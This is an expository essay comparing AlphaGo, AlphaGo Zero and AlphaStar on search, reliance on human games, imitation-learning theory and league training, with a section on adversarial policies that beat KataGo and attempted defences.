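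The defender of plain networks replied that AlphaGo Zero trains only on positions from its own games. In this view, search mostly makes learning more stable and perhaps ten times faster than self-play without it, and a network could also learn the results of human lookahead by imitating enough human games. Another reader asked why the speed-up should be only tenfold.

Suppose a greedy opening loses to an early attack. During training, AlphaGo Zero's search finds the attack from the opening position, and the network learns to avoid the greedy move even if no game ever included the attack. But the network gets no training on the positions that follow the attack, so it may not know how to defend if the attack arises another way. During a match, AlphaGo Zero can work out a defence by searching. AlphaStar can rely only on what it learned in training, and it learns about the attack only if a training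 opponent uses it.

No experiment measures the tenfold figure directly in Go. The nearest evidence comes from Atari, where Schrittwieser and colleagues compared MuZero with R2D2, an earlier program that learns without search. MuZero reached a median score of 2,041 percent of a human tester's after 20 billion frames of play, and R2D2 reached 1,921 percent after 37.5 billion. Search saved roughly half of the experience and improved the result slightly, which fits the idea that it speeds up learning. But search during play added little in Atari, so these games are an easy case for a network without search.

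The claim that search makes only a modest difference is much harder to defend for Go. The commenter expected a program without search to need at most 100 times AlphaZero's computing power, and probably less than ten times, to match AlphaZero's network alone. Even if that is right, the program would still be about 2,000 Elo points weaker than AlphaGo Zero with search. After 40 days of learning from searches, AlphaGo Zero's network alone still lacked most of the strength that search added. The claim is therefore wrong for Go if it refers to strength in a match, and untested if it refers to the computing power needed for training.

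AlphaStar Final reached Grandmaster level without search, so search is not necessary for very strong play in StarCraft. The 153-point gain from search in *AlphaStar Unplugged* does not show how much AlphaStar Final would gain, because that search could not choose units or targets and did not model the opponent's choices. The lack of search still matters when a human player tries a strategy that no agent in the league used. AlphaStar cannot spend the next few seconds working out an answer, and more thinking time or a faster computer would not help.

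## How much does each system depend on human games?

DeepMind eventually stopped using the human games that AlphaGo had started from, and got a stronger program. When it tried the same in StarCraft II, the agent was weaker than the easiest opponent built into the game.

### What human games gave AlphaGo

AlphaGo's policy network learned from human games to predict the player's move 57.0 percent of the time, and self-play then made it much stronger. Silver and colleagues report that, without any search, the self-trained version won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11 percent.

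The search still worked better with the human-trained version, so the human games apparently supplied variety as well as skill.

AlphaGo Zero acquired its skill and variety without human games. It learned to play well by copying its own search, and its variety came partly from random noise in that search. For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on human games from the KGS server. That network played better at first and predicted professionals' moves more accurately, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero had overtaken AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours, and after 72 hours it beat that program 100–0 in a match.

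The human-trained network in this comparison was never trained further by self-play, so the result doesn't show whether a head start from human games helps or hurts in the long run. AlphaGo Master, which learned from human games and then from self-play, provides a closer test. The 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11. Human games were at most a head start in Go, but they may not be why Master lost, because the two systems also differed in their inputs and their use of rollouts.

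### Three uses of human games in AlphaStar

DeepMind first trained one policy for each race to predict players' actions, using 971,000 replays from players rated above 3,500 MMR, the top 22 percent. It then trained these policies further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. In Protoss-versus-Protoss games, the extra training raised the win rate against the built-in elite opponent from 87 to 96 percent. On Battle.net the three imitation agents averaged 3,699 MMR, which Vinyals and colleagues report is above 84 percent of human players.

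Every agent in the league starts from these weights, just as AlphaGo's self-play network started from its imitation network. But human games also influence AlphaStar throughout reinforcement learning, in two ways that AlphaGo's self-play stage lacked.

The agent pays a penalty when its action probabilities move away from those of the imitation policy. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are the same. Suppose the imitation policy chooses ground units 90 percent of the time and air units 10 percent, and the agent chooses ground units with probability q. If the imitation policy's probabilities serve as the weights, the divergence is

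0.9 · ln(0.9 / q) + 0.1 · ln(0.1 / (1 − q))

The penalty is 0 at q = 0.9 and 0.37 at both q = 0.999 and q = 0.5. The agent therefore incurs the same penalty for almost giving up air units as for choosing them half the time.

The agent can also earn a reward for following a strategy from a human game. A statistic called z summarises the strategy. It records the build order (the first 20 buildings and units the player constructed) and which units, buildings, effects and upgrades were present during the game. The program draws z at random from the human games and gives it to the agent as an input.

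The program scores the build order by edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one list into another. If the human built a Pylon, two Gateways and a Cybernetics Core, and the agent built the same with only one Gateway, the distance is 1. The program scores the rest of z by Hamming distance, which counts the entries that differ. If the human had a Stargate and Void Rays and the agent had neither, that adds 2.

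Each kind of reward is active only 25 percent of the time. Agents also train without z, choosing their own strategy, and DeepMind used this unconditional policy in the public matches.

### Removing the human data

Vinyals and colleagues measured how much each use of human data added in Protoss-versus-Protoss games on one map. They trained only main agents, the kind that DeepMind later entered on Battle.net, for 10^10 steps each. They rated agents on a scale where an opponent that never acts is rated 0.

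| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation weights | 1,020 |
| + penalty for leaving the human policy | 1,400 |
| + rewards for following z | 1,540 |
| *Built-in "very easy" opponent* | *418* |
| *Built-in "elite" opponent* | *603* |

Starting from weights trained on human games made a large difference, but reinforcement learning then added only 84 points to what imitation had achieved. The penalty for departing from the human policy added another 380. A likely explanation is that without the penalty, the agent soon loses much of what it learned from people during reinforcement learning. AlphaStar therefore depends more on human games than AlphaGo did, because its agents need the human policy throughout training.

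The test opponents may exaggerate the effect. They included agents that DeepMind had trained to follow hand-picked human strategies, along with early members of the full league, all of which had started from human games. An agent that learned alone would find them unfamiliar, but that doesn't explain a rating 269 points below that of the easiest built-in opponent.

### Why random play finds good Go but not air units

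A game of Go between two random players still produces a winner, and the player who happened to capture more stones or surround more points tends to win. A program that learns by playing itself can pick up on that, and its opponent is always about as strong as it is. AlphaGo Zero improved this way, learning skills that win more games even when only partly mastered. After three hours of training it focused greedily on capturing stones, as beginners do, and after 19 hours it showed a grasp of which groups of stones can survive.

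Some StarCraft skills make a player worse until the player has mastered them. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to build ground units and control them well. If it builds air units and uses them naively, it will lose more often. To discover that air units are good, it would have to carry out a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps and then control the units skilfully, which is very unlikely to happen through random exploration.

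Suppose the agent wins half of its games with ground units but only 20 percent of the games in which it tries air units. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, its air games average −0.6, while its value network predicts about 0. The learning rule therefore makes the agent less likely to build air units after almost every attempt. With a hundred thousand games of practice, the agent might win 60 percent of its air games, but it will have stopped building air units long before then.

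All three uses of human data help with this problem. The imitation policy can already build every unit in the game, the penalty stops the probability of building air units from falling to nearly zero, and a z from a human game with air units rewards the agent for building them even when it loses.

Go has a milder version of the difficulty. A ladder is a capturing sequence that can run across the whole board, and it works only if the player carries it through. Ladders are among the first things people learn in Go, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training. Its search probably helped, because it can follow a ladder to the end without risking a real game. AlphaStar has no such search and has to learn from the games it plays.

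Vinyals and colleagues also point out that strategies found through self-play may not work against people. If no agent in training ever attacks with air units, none learns to defend against them, and a human who uses them may win easily. Human games therefore help prepare the agents for human opponents as well as helping them explore.

### Does human data hold AlphaStar back?

Liu grades the StarCraft problem by how much human data a solution uses. SC0 uses none, SC1 uses replays to train a starting policy, and SC3 is AlphaStar's version, which uses them in three ways. On this scale, AlphaGo solved the Go equivalent of SC1 and AlphaGo Zero that of SC0. Liu regards SC0 as the ideal problem and believes there is a huge gap between it and SC1. DeepMind's ablation is consistent with this, as the gap was 871 points between SC0 and SC1 and 520 between SC1 and SC3. If anything, a grade of 3 understates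 AlphaStar's use of human data, because some agents in the league are reset to the imitation weights several times during training.

Liu's more serious charge is that the human data discourages new tactics. The rewards for following z encourage the agent to imitate a human player instead of exploring, and the penalty keeps it close to the imitation policy. In Go, AlphaGo Zero came to prefer previously unknown corner sequences, which a program tied to human play might never have found. Vinyals and colleagues give the charge some support, reporting that AlphaStar doesn't seem to exploit its freer way of selecting units, which they attribute to what it learned from human players.

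*TStarBot-X* is evidence for the opposite view. Its researchers, at the Chinese company Tencent, first tried to reproduce AlphaStar's league with 288 graphics processors, whereas DeepMind had used 3,072 cores of its more specialised chips. Their agents kept improving, but within five days the league had lost most of its strategic variety. The researchers solved this with more human data, training six further imitation policies on games with particular units or strategies and using them as starting points for new agents.

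Human data widened the range of strategies in that league, but it may still have narrowed the range in DeepMind's much longer run. The ablation can't settle this because it stopped early, when the agents still had a great deal to learn from people. To test Liu's criticism directly, researchers would have to let the penalty fade late in a long run and see whether the agents then find better strategies.

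### The compounding-error problem

Before AlphaStar, there were good reasons to expect imitation to fail in a game as long as StarCraft. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell explain the standard one in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). Suppose a policy picks a different action from the expert with probability ε in the situations the expert meets. One mistake can lead to a situation the expert never met, where the policy has nothing to copy and may go wrong at every later step. Over T steps there are T chances to make the first mistake, and each can spoil up to T steps, so the policy can make up to about T²ε mistakes. For some problems the number does grow this fast.

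At an error rate ε of 1 in 10,000, T²ε is 2.25 for a Go game of T = 150 moves and 156 for a StarCraft player's T = 1,250 decisions, about 69 times as large. If T counts only one Go player's 75 moves, the ratio is 278.

With this argument in mind, Irpan did not expect imitation to work at all in StarCraft. He was surprised that the January 2019 imitation agent reached the level of a Gold league player.

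Irpan starts from DAgger, the remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed. The learner plays, the expert shows what they would have done in the situations the learner reached, and the learner trains on those answers too. DeepMind's imitation stage used only recorded games, with no expert to ask. Irpan suggests that a very large collection of games by players of different strengths partly makes up for this, because weaker players get into trouble and their games show how to get out of it. He had noticed something similar with robots, which learned to grasp objects better when their training data included small random errors.

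The bound is also very pessimistic for both games. AlphaGo's policy network chose a different move from the human player 43 percent of the time, so T²ε comes to 9,675 mistakes in a game of 150 moves. Most of those differences can't have been serious mistakes, since several moves are often about equally good. In StarCraft, sending an army to a point next to the one the human chose counts as an error but changes almost nothing.

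Ross and colleagues show that the loss is much smaller when mistakes are easy to repair. If the expert could take over after any single mistake and limit the extra loss to u, a policy with error rate ε in the situations it reaches itself would lose at most uTε. This bound grows in proportion to the game length T, so for the same u and ε it would be only about 8 times larger for StarCraft than for Go.

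### Newer theory on long games

The theory has changed since AlphaStar. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that the loss from imitation need not grow with the length of the game at all. (Behaviour cloning is the plain kind of imitation learning that DeepMind used, in which a policy learns only from recordings.)

Their argument is about whole games instead of single steps. Until the learner first departs from the expert, it faces only situations that the expert has also met. The probability that the two differ somewhere during a game is therefore the same whether the expert or the learner is playing. After the first departure, the learner can lose at most R, the total reward at stake. In a game that rewards only the final result, R is the same however long the game lasts.

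This accounting changes the earlier example. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of departing from the expert at least once is 1.5 percent over Go's 150 steps and 11.8 percent over StarCraft's 1,250. StarCraft is then 8 times worse than Go, the same ratio as when mistakes are easily repaired.

The rest of the dependence on length disappears if the training maximises the log probability of the expert's actions and one set of weights handles every step. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the expected loss is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

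8R · log(2|Π| / δ) / n

Here n is the number of recorded games and |Π| is the number of different policies the learner could end up with. The length T does not appear. For experts who vary their play, as people do, halving the loss takes about four times as many games instead of twice as many, but T is still absent. Foster and colleagues also trained policies on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the loss did not grow as they lengthened the tasks.

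AlphaStar meets several of these conditions. It learned from the log probabilities of human actions, it uses the same network at every step, and only the result of the game counts. The theorem also requires that the network be able to represent the expert exactly, which is doubtful when the expert is a mixture of many thousands of people. AlphaStar's policy has 55 million weights, so at 32 bits each, log|Π| is about 1.2 billion. That is over a thousand times the number of replays, which makes the theorem's upper limit on the loss far larger than the most a player can lose. The theorem explains why the length of a game alone need not ruin imitation, but it doesn't predict how well AlphaStar's imitation should have worked.

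Later papers have found conditions under which length matters again, and several of these conditions apply to StarCraft. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) studies a learner that can't represent the expert's behavior. In the worst case, efficient training methods probably can't avoid magnifying this mismatch in proportion to the length T. AlphaStar probably has some mismatch of this kind, because a person watching a screen and an agent reading a list of units receive different information.

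*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies experts who sometimes slip. If a slip replaces the intended action in a fraction η of steps, the number of recordings a learner needs to play as well as the expert would without slips grows roughly as (1 − η)^−T, where T is the number of steps. With slips in 1 percent of steps, that factor is about 4.5 for 150 steps and about 290,000 for 1,250. A learner that can question the expert during its own play avoids this exponential growth. The result concerns surpassing the demonstrators, since a policy that copies their play, slips included, can still match them.

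Imitation can also do badly in games where an opponent can steer play into situations that the recordings don't cover, as Freihaut, Viano and colleagues show in *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025). *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) proves that in some games no method that learns only from recordings can find an equilibrium, a strategy that leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. According to *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), even a very small imitation error doesn't guarantee that a policy is hard to exploit. The 84 percent figure comes from an easier test, in which AlphaStar played ordinary players who didn't know whom they were facing. An opponent looking for weaknesses might have done much better against the imitation agent.

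Robots face a still worse version of the problem. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a case where the error of a policy that sees only the current state grows as 2^T, and shows that predicting actions from past states reduces it. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to robots choosing from a continuous range of movements. AlphaStar has a finite list of choices at every step, including 65,536 target points, so the 2^T result doesn't carry over directly.

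AlphaStar's imitation of human players was only modestly successful. The agents finished their imitation training on games by players rated above 6,200, but their average rating was 3,699, slightly above the minimum in the original data. Under the formula Vinyals and colleagues use for Battle.net ratings, a player rated 2,500 points below an opponent has practically no chance of winning. Compounding errors, human mistakes and the small number of top-level games could all have contributed to the gap. Imitation still gave reinforcement learning a workable starting point, and the remaining improvement came from self-play.

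### Lack of computing power or a feature of the game?

AlphaStar's dependence on human games might be explained by limited computing power. The ablation without human data ran for 10^10 steps, while *TStarBot-X* calculates that each main agent in the full league produced 86 saved copies, one every 2 × 10^9 steps. Each main agent therefore trained for about 1.7 × 10^11 steps, 17 times as many. At the league's speed, the ablation would have taken about 60 hours, compared with 44 days for a main agent.

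But 60 hours is a long time by the standards of Go, where AlphaGo Zero overtook its human-trained counterpart within a day. At 1,250 decisions a game, 10^10 steps is about 8 million games from one player's side, or about 4 million if the count includes the second use of each stretch of play. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run took 4.9 million games. Counting games leaves out AlphaGo Zero's search, which ran over a trillion simulations, around a hundred times the number of steps in the ablation. Even so, an agent that can't match the easiest built-in opponent after millions of games has hardly begun to learn, and the air-unit argument suggests why more of the same training might not help.

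Generals.io is a simpler real-time strategy game than StarCraft II. Players move armies across a grid under fog of war and try to capture the enemy's base. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent from random weights, without human games, a league or any reward except the result. Seven days of training on four graphics processors produced an agent that finished first in all ten weekly rankings of a two-month test and beat the two best human players 189–67 and 32–18. Hidden information, simultaneous moves and games of several hundred turns therefore don't make human data necessary.

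Straka and colleagues also tested the effect of extra rewards for intermediate progress. Agents that received these rewards were 150 Elo points ahead of agents that didn't after 24 hours of training, but only 90 points ahead after 48. The researchers suspect that the lead would shrink further with more training, as the computing-power interpretation predicts.

Yet their agent could not learn from the normal game at first, because random players almost never captured the enemy's base. The researchers started with the bases two to six steps apart and moved them further apart in stages as the agent improved, until they reached the normal distance of at least 17. Generals.io also has only one kind of unit, so it has nothing like StarCraft II's air units, which an agent must build and master before they become useful. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 also learned without human games,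 but it relied on detailed rewards that people had designed.

This suggests that a system learning StarCraft needs some kind of help, but not recorded games in particular. Human games happened to be plentiful and solved several problems at once. Easier starting positions or designed rewards might have worked instead, though they would also have brought in human knowledge. That knowledge can now come through language models too. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) had coding agents write StarCraft II programs without starter code or an existing bot framework. The best program won all 16 test games against the strongest built-in opponent, which cheats. The models that wrote the programs had learned from an enormous amount of human text.

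A longer training run without human data would help decide between the two readings. Training one such agent for as long as a main agent in the league would have taken about a twelfth of the league's computing power, since the league trained 12 agents in parallel. If the agent's rating rose from 149 to near 1,540, the dependence on human games would be mostly a matter of computing power. If its rating stayed below that of the easiest built-in opponent, the air-unit argument would look right. Vinyals and colleagues report no such run.

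## Why did AlphaStar train in a league?

AlphaStar trained in a league because DeepMind expected that agents using plain self-play in StarCraft would keep cycling through strategies that beat one another without getting stronger overall. Human games gave the agents a range of strategies to start from, but during reinforcement learning an agent learns only from the games it plays, so its opponents determine which strategies it learns to beat. AlphaGo Zero needed only one opponent, the best version of itself so far. AlphaStar's league had produced almost 900 distinct players by the end of training.

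### Going in circles

A program that learns rock-paper-scissors by always training against its latest version can end up back where it started. If the first version plays rock, the next learns paper, the one after that learns scissors, and the one after that learns rock again. Each version beats its predecessor every game, so a rating based only on games between successive versions would rise forever.

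StarCraft has many non-transitive strategies, which beat one another in a circle. A player who spends everything on workers loses to an early attack, an early attack fails against a player who has built defences, and a player who builds defences falls behind one who spends the same money on workers. An agent that trains only against its current self can cycle through such strategies, each time forgetting how to beat the ones it no longer uses.

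AlphaGo Zero's training had no protection against cycling. Each new network had to beat the best one so far, but it could do that and still lose to an older one, as paper beats rock but loses to scissors. Silver and colleagues still report smooth progress, without the oscillations and forgetting that earlier research had led people to expect. This is probably because most Go skills work against any opponent. A player who learns to read captures more accurately does better against everyone, including earlier versions of itself. Consistent with this explanation, AlphaGo Zero decisively beat AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master, although it had never trained with either. Learning from its own search probably helped too.

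### Choosing opponents from the past

Fictitious self-play avoids this cycle by training each new version against all previous versions, with an equal chance of meeting each. Once the pool contains rock, paper and scissors in equal numbers, every choice averages zero against it, so none does better than another. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the mixture of all versions converges to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. This guarantee applies to the mixture, not to the newest version alone, and assumes that each new version is the best possible reply to the pool. A neural network trained for a limited time only approximates that reply.

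In its 2016 self-play stage, AlphaGo already trained much like this, by playing against a pool of its earlier versions. DeepMind dropped the pool in AlphaGo Zero and got a stronger program.

Choosing opponents with equal probability wastes games, because a strong agent beats most of its predecessors almost every time. Vinyals and colleagues therefore introduced prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP). If x is the learner's win rate against an opponent, PFSP chooses that opponent with probability f(x) divided by the sum of f over all candidates. They used two versions of f, and the table shows what each does with three opponents that the learner beats 90, 50 and 20 percent of the time.

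| Learner's win rate x | Chance of a meeting with f = (1 − x)² | Chance of a meeting with f = x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 71% | 32% |

With (1 − x)², the learner plays most of its games against the opponents that beat it. The exponent can be any positive number, and a larger one concentrates the games further on those opponents. With x(1 − x), the learner mostly plays opponents near its own level. DeepMind used this weighting for agents that would otherwise lose nearly every game and learn little.

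The first weighting matters most when a single opponent exploits a weakness that the others don't. Suppose an agent beats 899 players in 90 percent of games and loses every game to one player with an unusual early attack. Under fictitious self-play, it meets that attack about once in 900 games, and learning to win every game against it would raise its average win rate by only 0.1 percentage points. With (1 − x)², the attacker has a weight of 1 and each of the others 0.01, so the agent meets the attack in about 10 percent of its PFSP games. Vinyals and colleagues describe this as moving from maximising the average result towards maximising the worst one.

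### Three kinds of agent

PFSP can only choose among existing opponents, so if no agent has discovered a trick, the main agent never has to learn to stop it. DeepMind therefore trained some agents only to find weaknesses. The league had 12 learning agents at any time, and frozen copies of them joined it as players.

| Agent | Opponents | When a copy joins the league | Reset to the imitation weights |
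|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent (one per race) | 35% self-play, 50% PFSP against all past players, 15% PFSP against main players it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | every 2 × 10^9 steps | never |
| Main exploiter (one per race) | the current main agents | after beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 × 10^9 steps | every time a copy joins |
| League exploiter (two per race) | PFSP against all past players | after beating every player in over 70% of games, or after 2 × 10^9 steps | with 25% probability when a copy joins |

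If a main agent has no forgotten players or strong exploiters to practise against, it uses the remaining 15 percent of its games for more self-play. While a main exploiter wins less than 20 percent of its games, it plays half of them against earlier versions of the main agents.

An exploiter can put everything into one early attack, even if most other agents could easily stop it, because it doesn't have to be a good all-round player. Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the current main agents, while league exploiters look for strategies that no agent in the league can beat. Resetting exploiters to the imitation weights keeps them from converging on the main agents' style of play and leads them to a new strategy each time.

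Finding weaknesses this way takes a lot of computation. All 12 agents used the same amount of hardware, so three quarters of the league's computing power went to agents that never played on Battle.net.

### What the league added

Vinyals and colleagues tested the choice of opponents in the same kind of short, single-map run they used to test the human data, again training only main agents. They measured forgetting by each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

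| Opponents in training | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally (fictitious self-play) | 1,143 | 69% |
| PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half PFSP | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play did much better than the risk of going in circles would suggest. Its rating was only 21 points below that of the best mixture and almost 400 above that of fictitious self-play, presumably because an agent learns fastest from an opponent of its own strength. But the last column shows some forgetting. On average, at least one earlier version could beat the self-play agent slightly more than half the time. Adding PFSP removed most of this forgetting without lowering the rating.

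Exploiters made a larger difference to the rating. The next table adds relative population performance, which is the expected result of one league against another when each picks an agent for every game using the best possible probabilities. A league scores badly if it has a weakness that the other can exploit.

| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
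| + main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| + league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

The two kinds of exploiter together added 284 points, compared with 380 for the penalty that keeps agents close to human play. Some of the exploiters' gain may come from the choice of test opponents, which included 20 early league exploiters from the full run, so agents that had trained with exploiters had already met similar play. A league with exploiters also trains more agents, so the comparison doesn't hold computation equal. Still, both effects are large, and they come from a run that lasted only a small fraction of the full 44 days.

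In the full run, the main agents steadily improved against 17 held-out agents that followed hand-picked strategies, such as a cannon rush (building armed towers next to the enemy base). The main exploiters' results got worse over time, which Vinyals and colleagues took as a sign that the main agents had become more robust. But a main exploiter restarts from the imitation weights and has about a day to catch up with a main agent that has trained for weeks. It may fail because the gap in general skill has grown too wide to close in a day, even if the main agent still has a weakness.

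Results from Tencent's smaller league support this reading. *TStarBot-X* reports that exploiters with shortened training periods could hardly catch up with the main agent, and that the problem worsened as training went on.

### Counting the circles

Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind also counted the rock-paper-scissors cycles among the league's players, in which each of three players beat the next in at least 70 percent of games. They found about 3,000,000 cycles that involved at least one exploiter and about 200 that involved only main agents.

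The raw counts exaggerate the contrast because the league contained many more exploiters than main agents. With 86 saved copies of each of the three main agents, there were about 2.8 million possible trios of main players, and 200 of them, or 0.007 percent, formed circles. The league of 900 had about 118 million other trios, and 3,000,000 of those, or about 2.5 percent, formed circles. A trio with an exploiter was therefore about 360 times as likely to form a circle. Even 2.5 percent is not very high, since a quarter of all trios would form circles if a coin toss fixed the winner of each pairing.

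The main agents' own history was therefore almost as orderly as AlphaGo Zero's. The league was designed to produce this result, and the main agents spent half or more of their games practising against past players, so their orderly history doesn't show that StarCraft has few circles among strong players. Self-play's 46 percent in the forgetting test suggests that the history would have been less orderly without such practice.

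### Superhuman Go programs have circles too

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play and search in much the same way as AlphaZero. Until then, it was reasonable to think that circles were a problem for StarCraft but not for Go.

The attackers froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary began with random weights and learned only from its own moves. When it searched, it predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's own network. It first practised against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved. It played nearly the same role as a main exploiter in AlphaStar's league, but it had a different starting point and trained for much longer.

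The first adversary exploited the rules by getting KataGo to pass too early. It won on points in 99.9 percent of games, but only when KataGo played with little or no search. A simple rule against early passing stopped it completely. The attackers then trained a new adversary against KataGo with that rule in place, and it won in a different way.

The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo's network evaluates the ring as safe even as it runs out of liberties. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent, and it often detects the danger only one move before losing the ring.

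| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% (1,048 games) |
| 4,096 simulations | 97.3% (1,000 games) |
| 1 million simulations | 82% (50 games) |
| 10 million simulations | 72% (50 games) |

KataGo is already much stronger than any human with 4,096 simulations, and 10 million take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Search therefore weakens the attack without stopping it. Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs. This cycle, like the one in rock-paper-scissors, includes a program far stronger than AlphaGo Lee.

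Wang and colleagues point out that the result conflicts with Czarnecki and colleagues' (2020) argument that games such as Go become more transitive as players get better. That argument may still be right about players who all try to play well, but the adversary doesn't, and self-play gives a program no practice against such an opponent.

People can use the attack too. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90 percent of games on a public server. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone handicap, meaning it had nine stones on the board before play began.

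A match in July 2026 shows how large that advantage is. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, became the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, with a two-stone handicap in his favour (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*). He won the series 2–1 (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*). So in ordinary play even the top-ranked human needs a head start to compete with KataGo, although someone who knows the right trick can beat it while giving it nine stones.

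### Attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo's developers responded to the ring attack in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games from positions where the attack was already under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network that ran only 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 percent of games against a defended network with 4,096 simulations, using a slightly different ring.

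Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first, KataGo's own, was much more training on such positions. The second alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case the weakness came from the way sliding filters process a board. All three programs beat old attacks but lost to new ones.

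| Defended program | New attack | Attack's win rate | Defender's search per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" attack, without a ring | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | final attacker of the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | attacker trained separately | 81% | 512 |
| Transformer network | adapted ring attack | 78% | 65,536 |

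In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and the rule against repeating a position then prevents it from taking one back. The separately trained attacker used less than 5 percent of the computing power that went into its victim. The defences helped somewhat, since the same attacker won only 4 percent of games when the defender searched 4,096 simulations per move.

The nine-round experiment amounts to a small league with one main agent and one exploiter. KataGo played 18 percent of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and AlphaStar's main agents played a similar share of their games against exploiters. KataGo learned to beat all the attackers it had faced, but it did not learn the general lesson that rings can be captured, which Tseng and colleagues say humans can easily teach a novice.

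This doesn't settle whether a full league would protect a Go program, because each attacker in the series continued from the previous one and all of them used some form of ring. AlphaStar's resets and league exploiters are meant to prevent this lack of variety. Because the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of the weakness. A program that plays only against itself may never meet the positions that expose its mistakes. Both Tseng's group and Wang's suggest training with populations of agents as a possible remedy, though this would take more computing power.

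Players were still reporting the weakness in 2026. In a livestream that August, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said that people can beat the best Go programs by playing deliberately chaotic, stupid-looking moves, even when the program has nine extra stones, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). He also said he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known the trick then. This is speculation, but plausible, because an earlier attack by Timbers and colleagues won 65 percent of games against a replica of AlphaZero with 800 simulations per move. David Wu, who created KataGo, says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that Go programs still struggle with circular groups, among other things.

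KataGo now has transformer networks of its own. The analysis service AI Sensei found that they misread complicated fights less often, but its announcement gives no results for ring attacks. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained is a reason not to assume that the new design has solved the problem.

### How exploitable was AlphaStar?

Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that DeepMind's public test of AlphaStar did not directly measure how easily someone could exploit it by playing it repeatedly. AlphaStar Final played 30 games with each race under anonymous accounts, so its opponents had no chance to study it and come back with a plan. The team stopped testing an earlier version after players began to recognise it. Some human players did find weaknesses within a single game, but nobody has published an attack on AlphaStar Final comparable to the one on KataGo.

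The main exploiters were the closest thing to such an attack, but they had much less training relative to their targets. A main exploiter could train for at most 4 × 10^9 steps before its reset, a little over 2 percent of a main agent's total. The ring adversary used about 14 percent of KataGo's training computation, and even later attacks that needed less computation used around 5 percent. The exploiters had a head start from human games, whereas the first ring adversary started from scratch. Still, the exploiters' declining success is only weak evidence that AlphaStar Final would have survived a longer attack.

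AlphaStar probably had weaknesses that a determined attacker could have found, though there are reasons to doubt it. Unlike KataGo, it trained against opponents whose whole purpose was to find its mistakes, and the ablation shows that this made the league harder to exploit. But KataGo still loses to a strategy that amateurs can refute, even though it sees the entire board and checks thousands of positions before each move. AlphaStar had to cope with hidden information and did not use search.

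These attacks also suggest that AlphaGo could have improved smoothly and won 60 straight online games despite a serious blind spot, if no opponent happened to play the strategy that would expose it. StarCraft players use counter-strategies all the time, so an agent with similar gaps would soon meet someone who exploited them.

### Later leagues

Few groups have the compute to run DeepMind's version of the league, and later designs mainly try to get useful opponents with less of it. With DeepMind's training periods for exploiters, a single period in *TStarBot-X* would have taken more than ten days, and the league would have had too few players to be useful. The project started some exploiters from its extra imitation policies. It also used another type of exploiter that kept adding opponents about as strong as the main agent, which made the main agent's training more stable.

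*An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) applies league training outside StarCraft, to teams of agents in a simulated football game. It chooses opponents with prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP) and uses exploiters to discover new styles of play. The main agent tries to beat every policy in the pool, which is meant to teach it general skills rather than answers to a few selected opponents.

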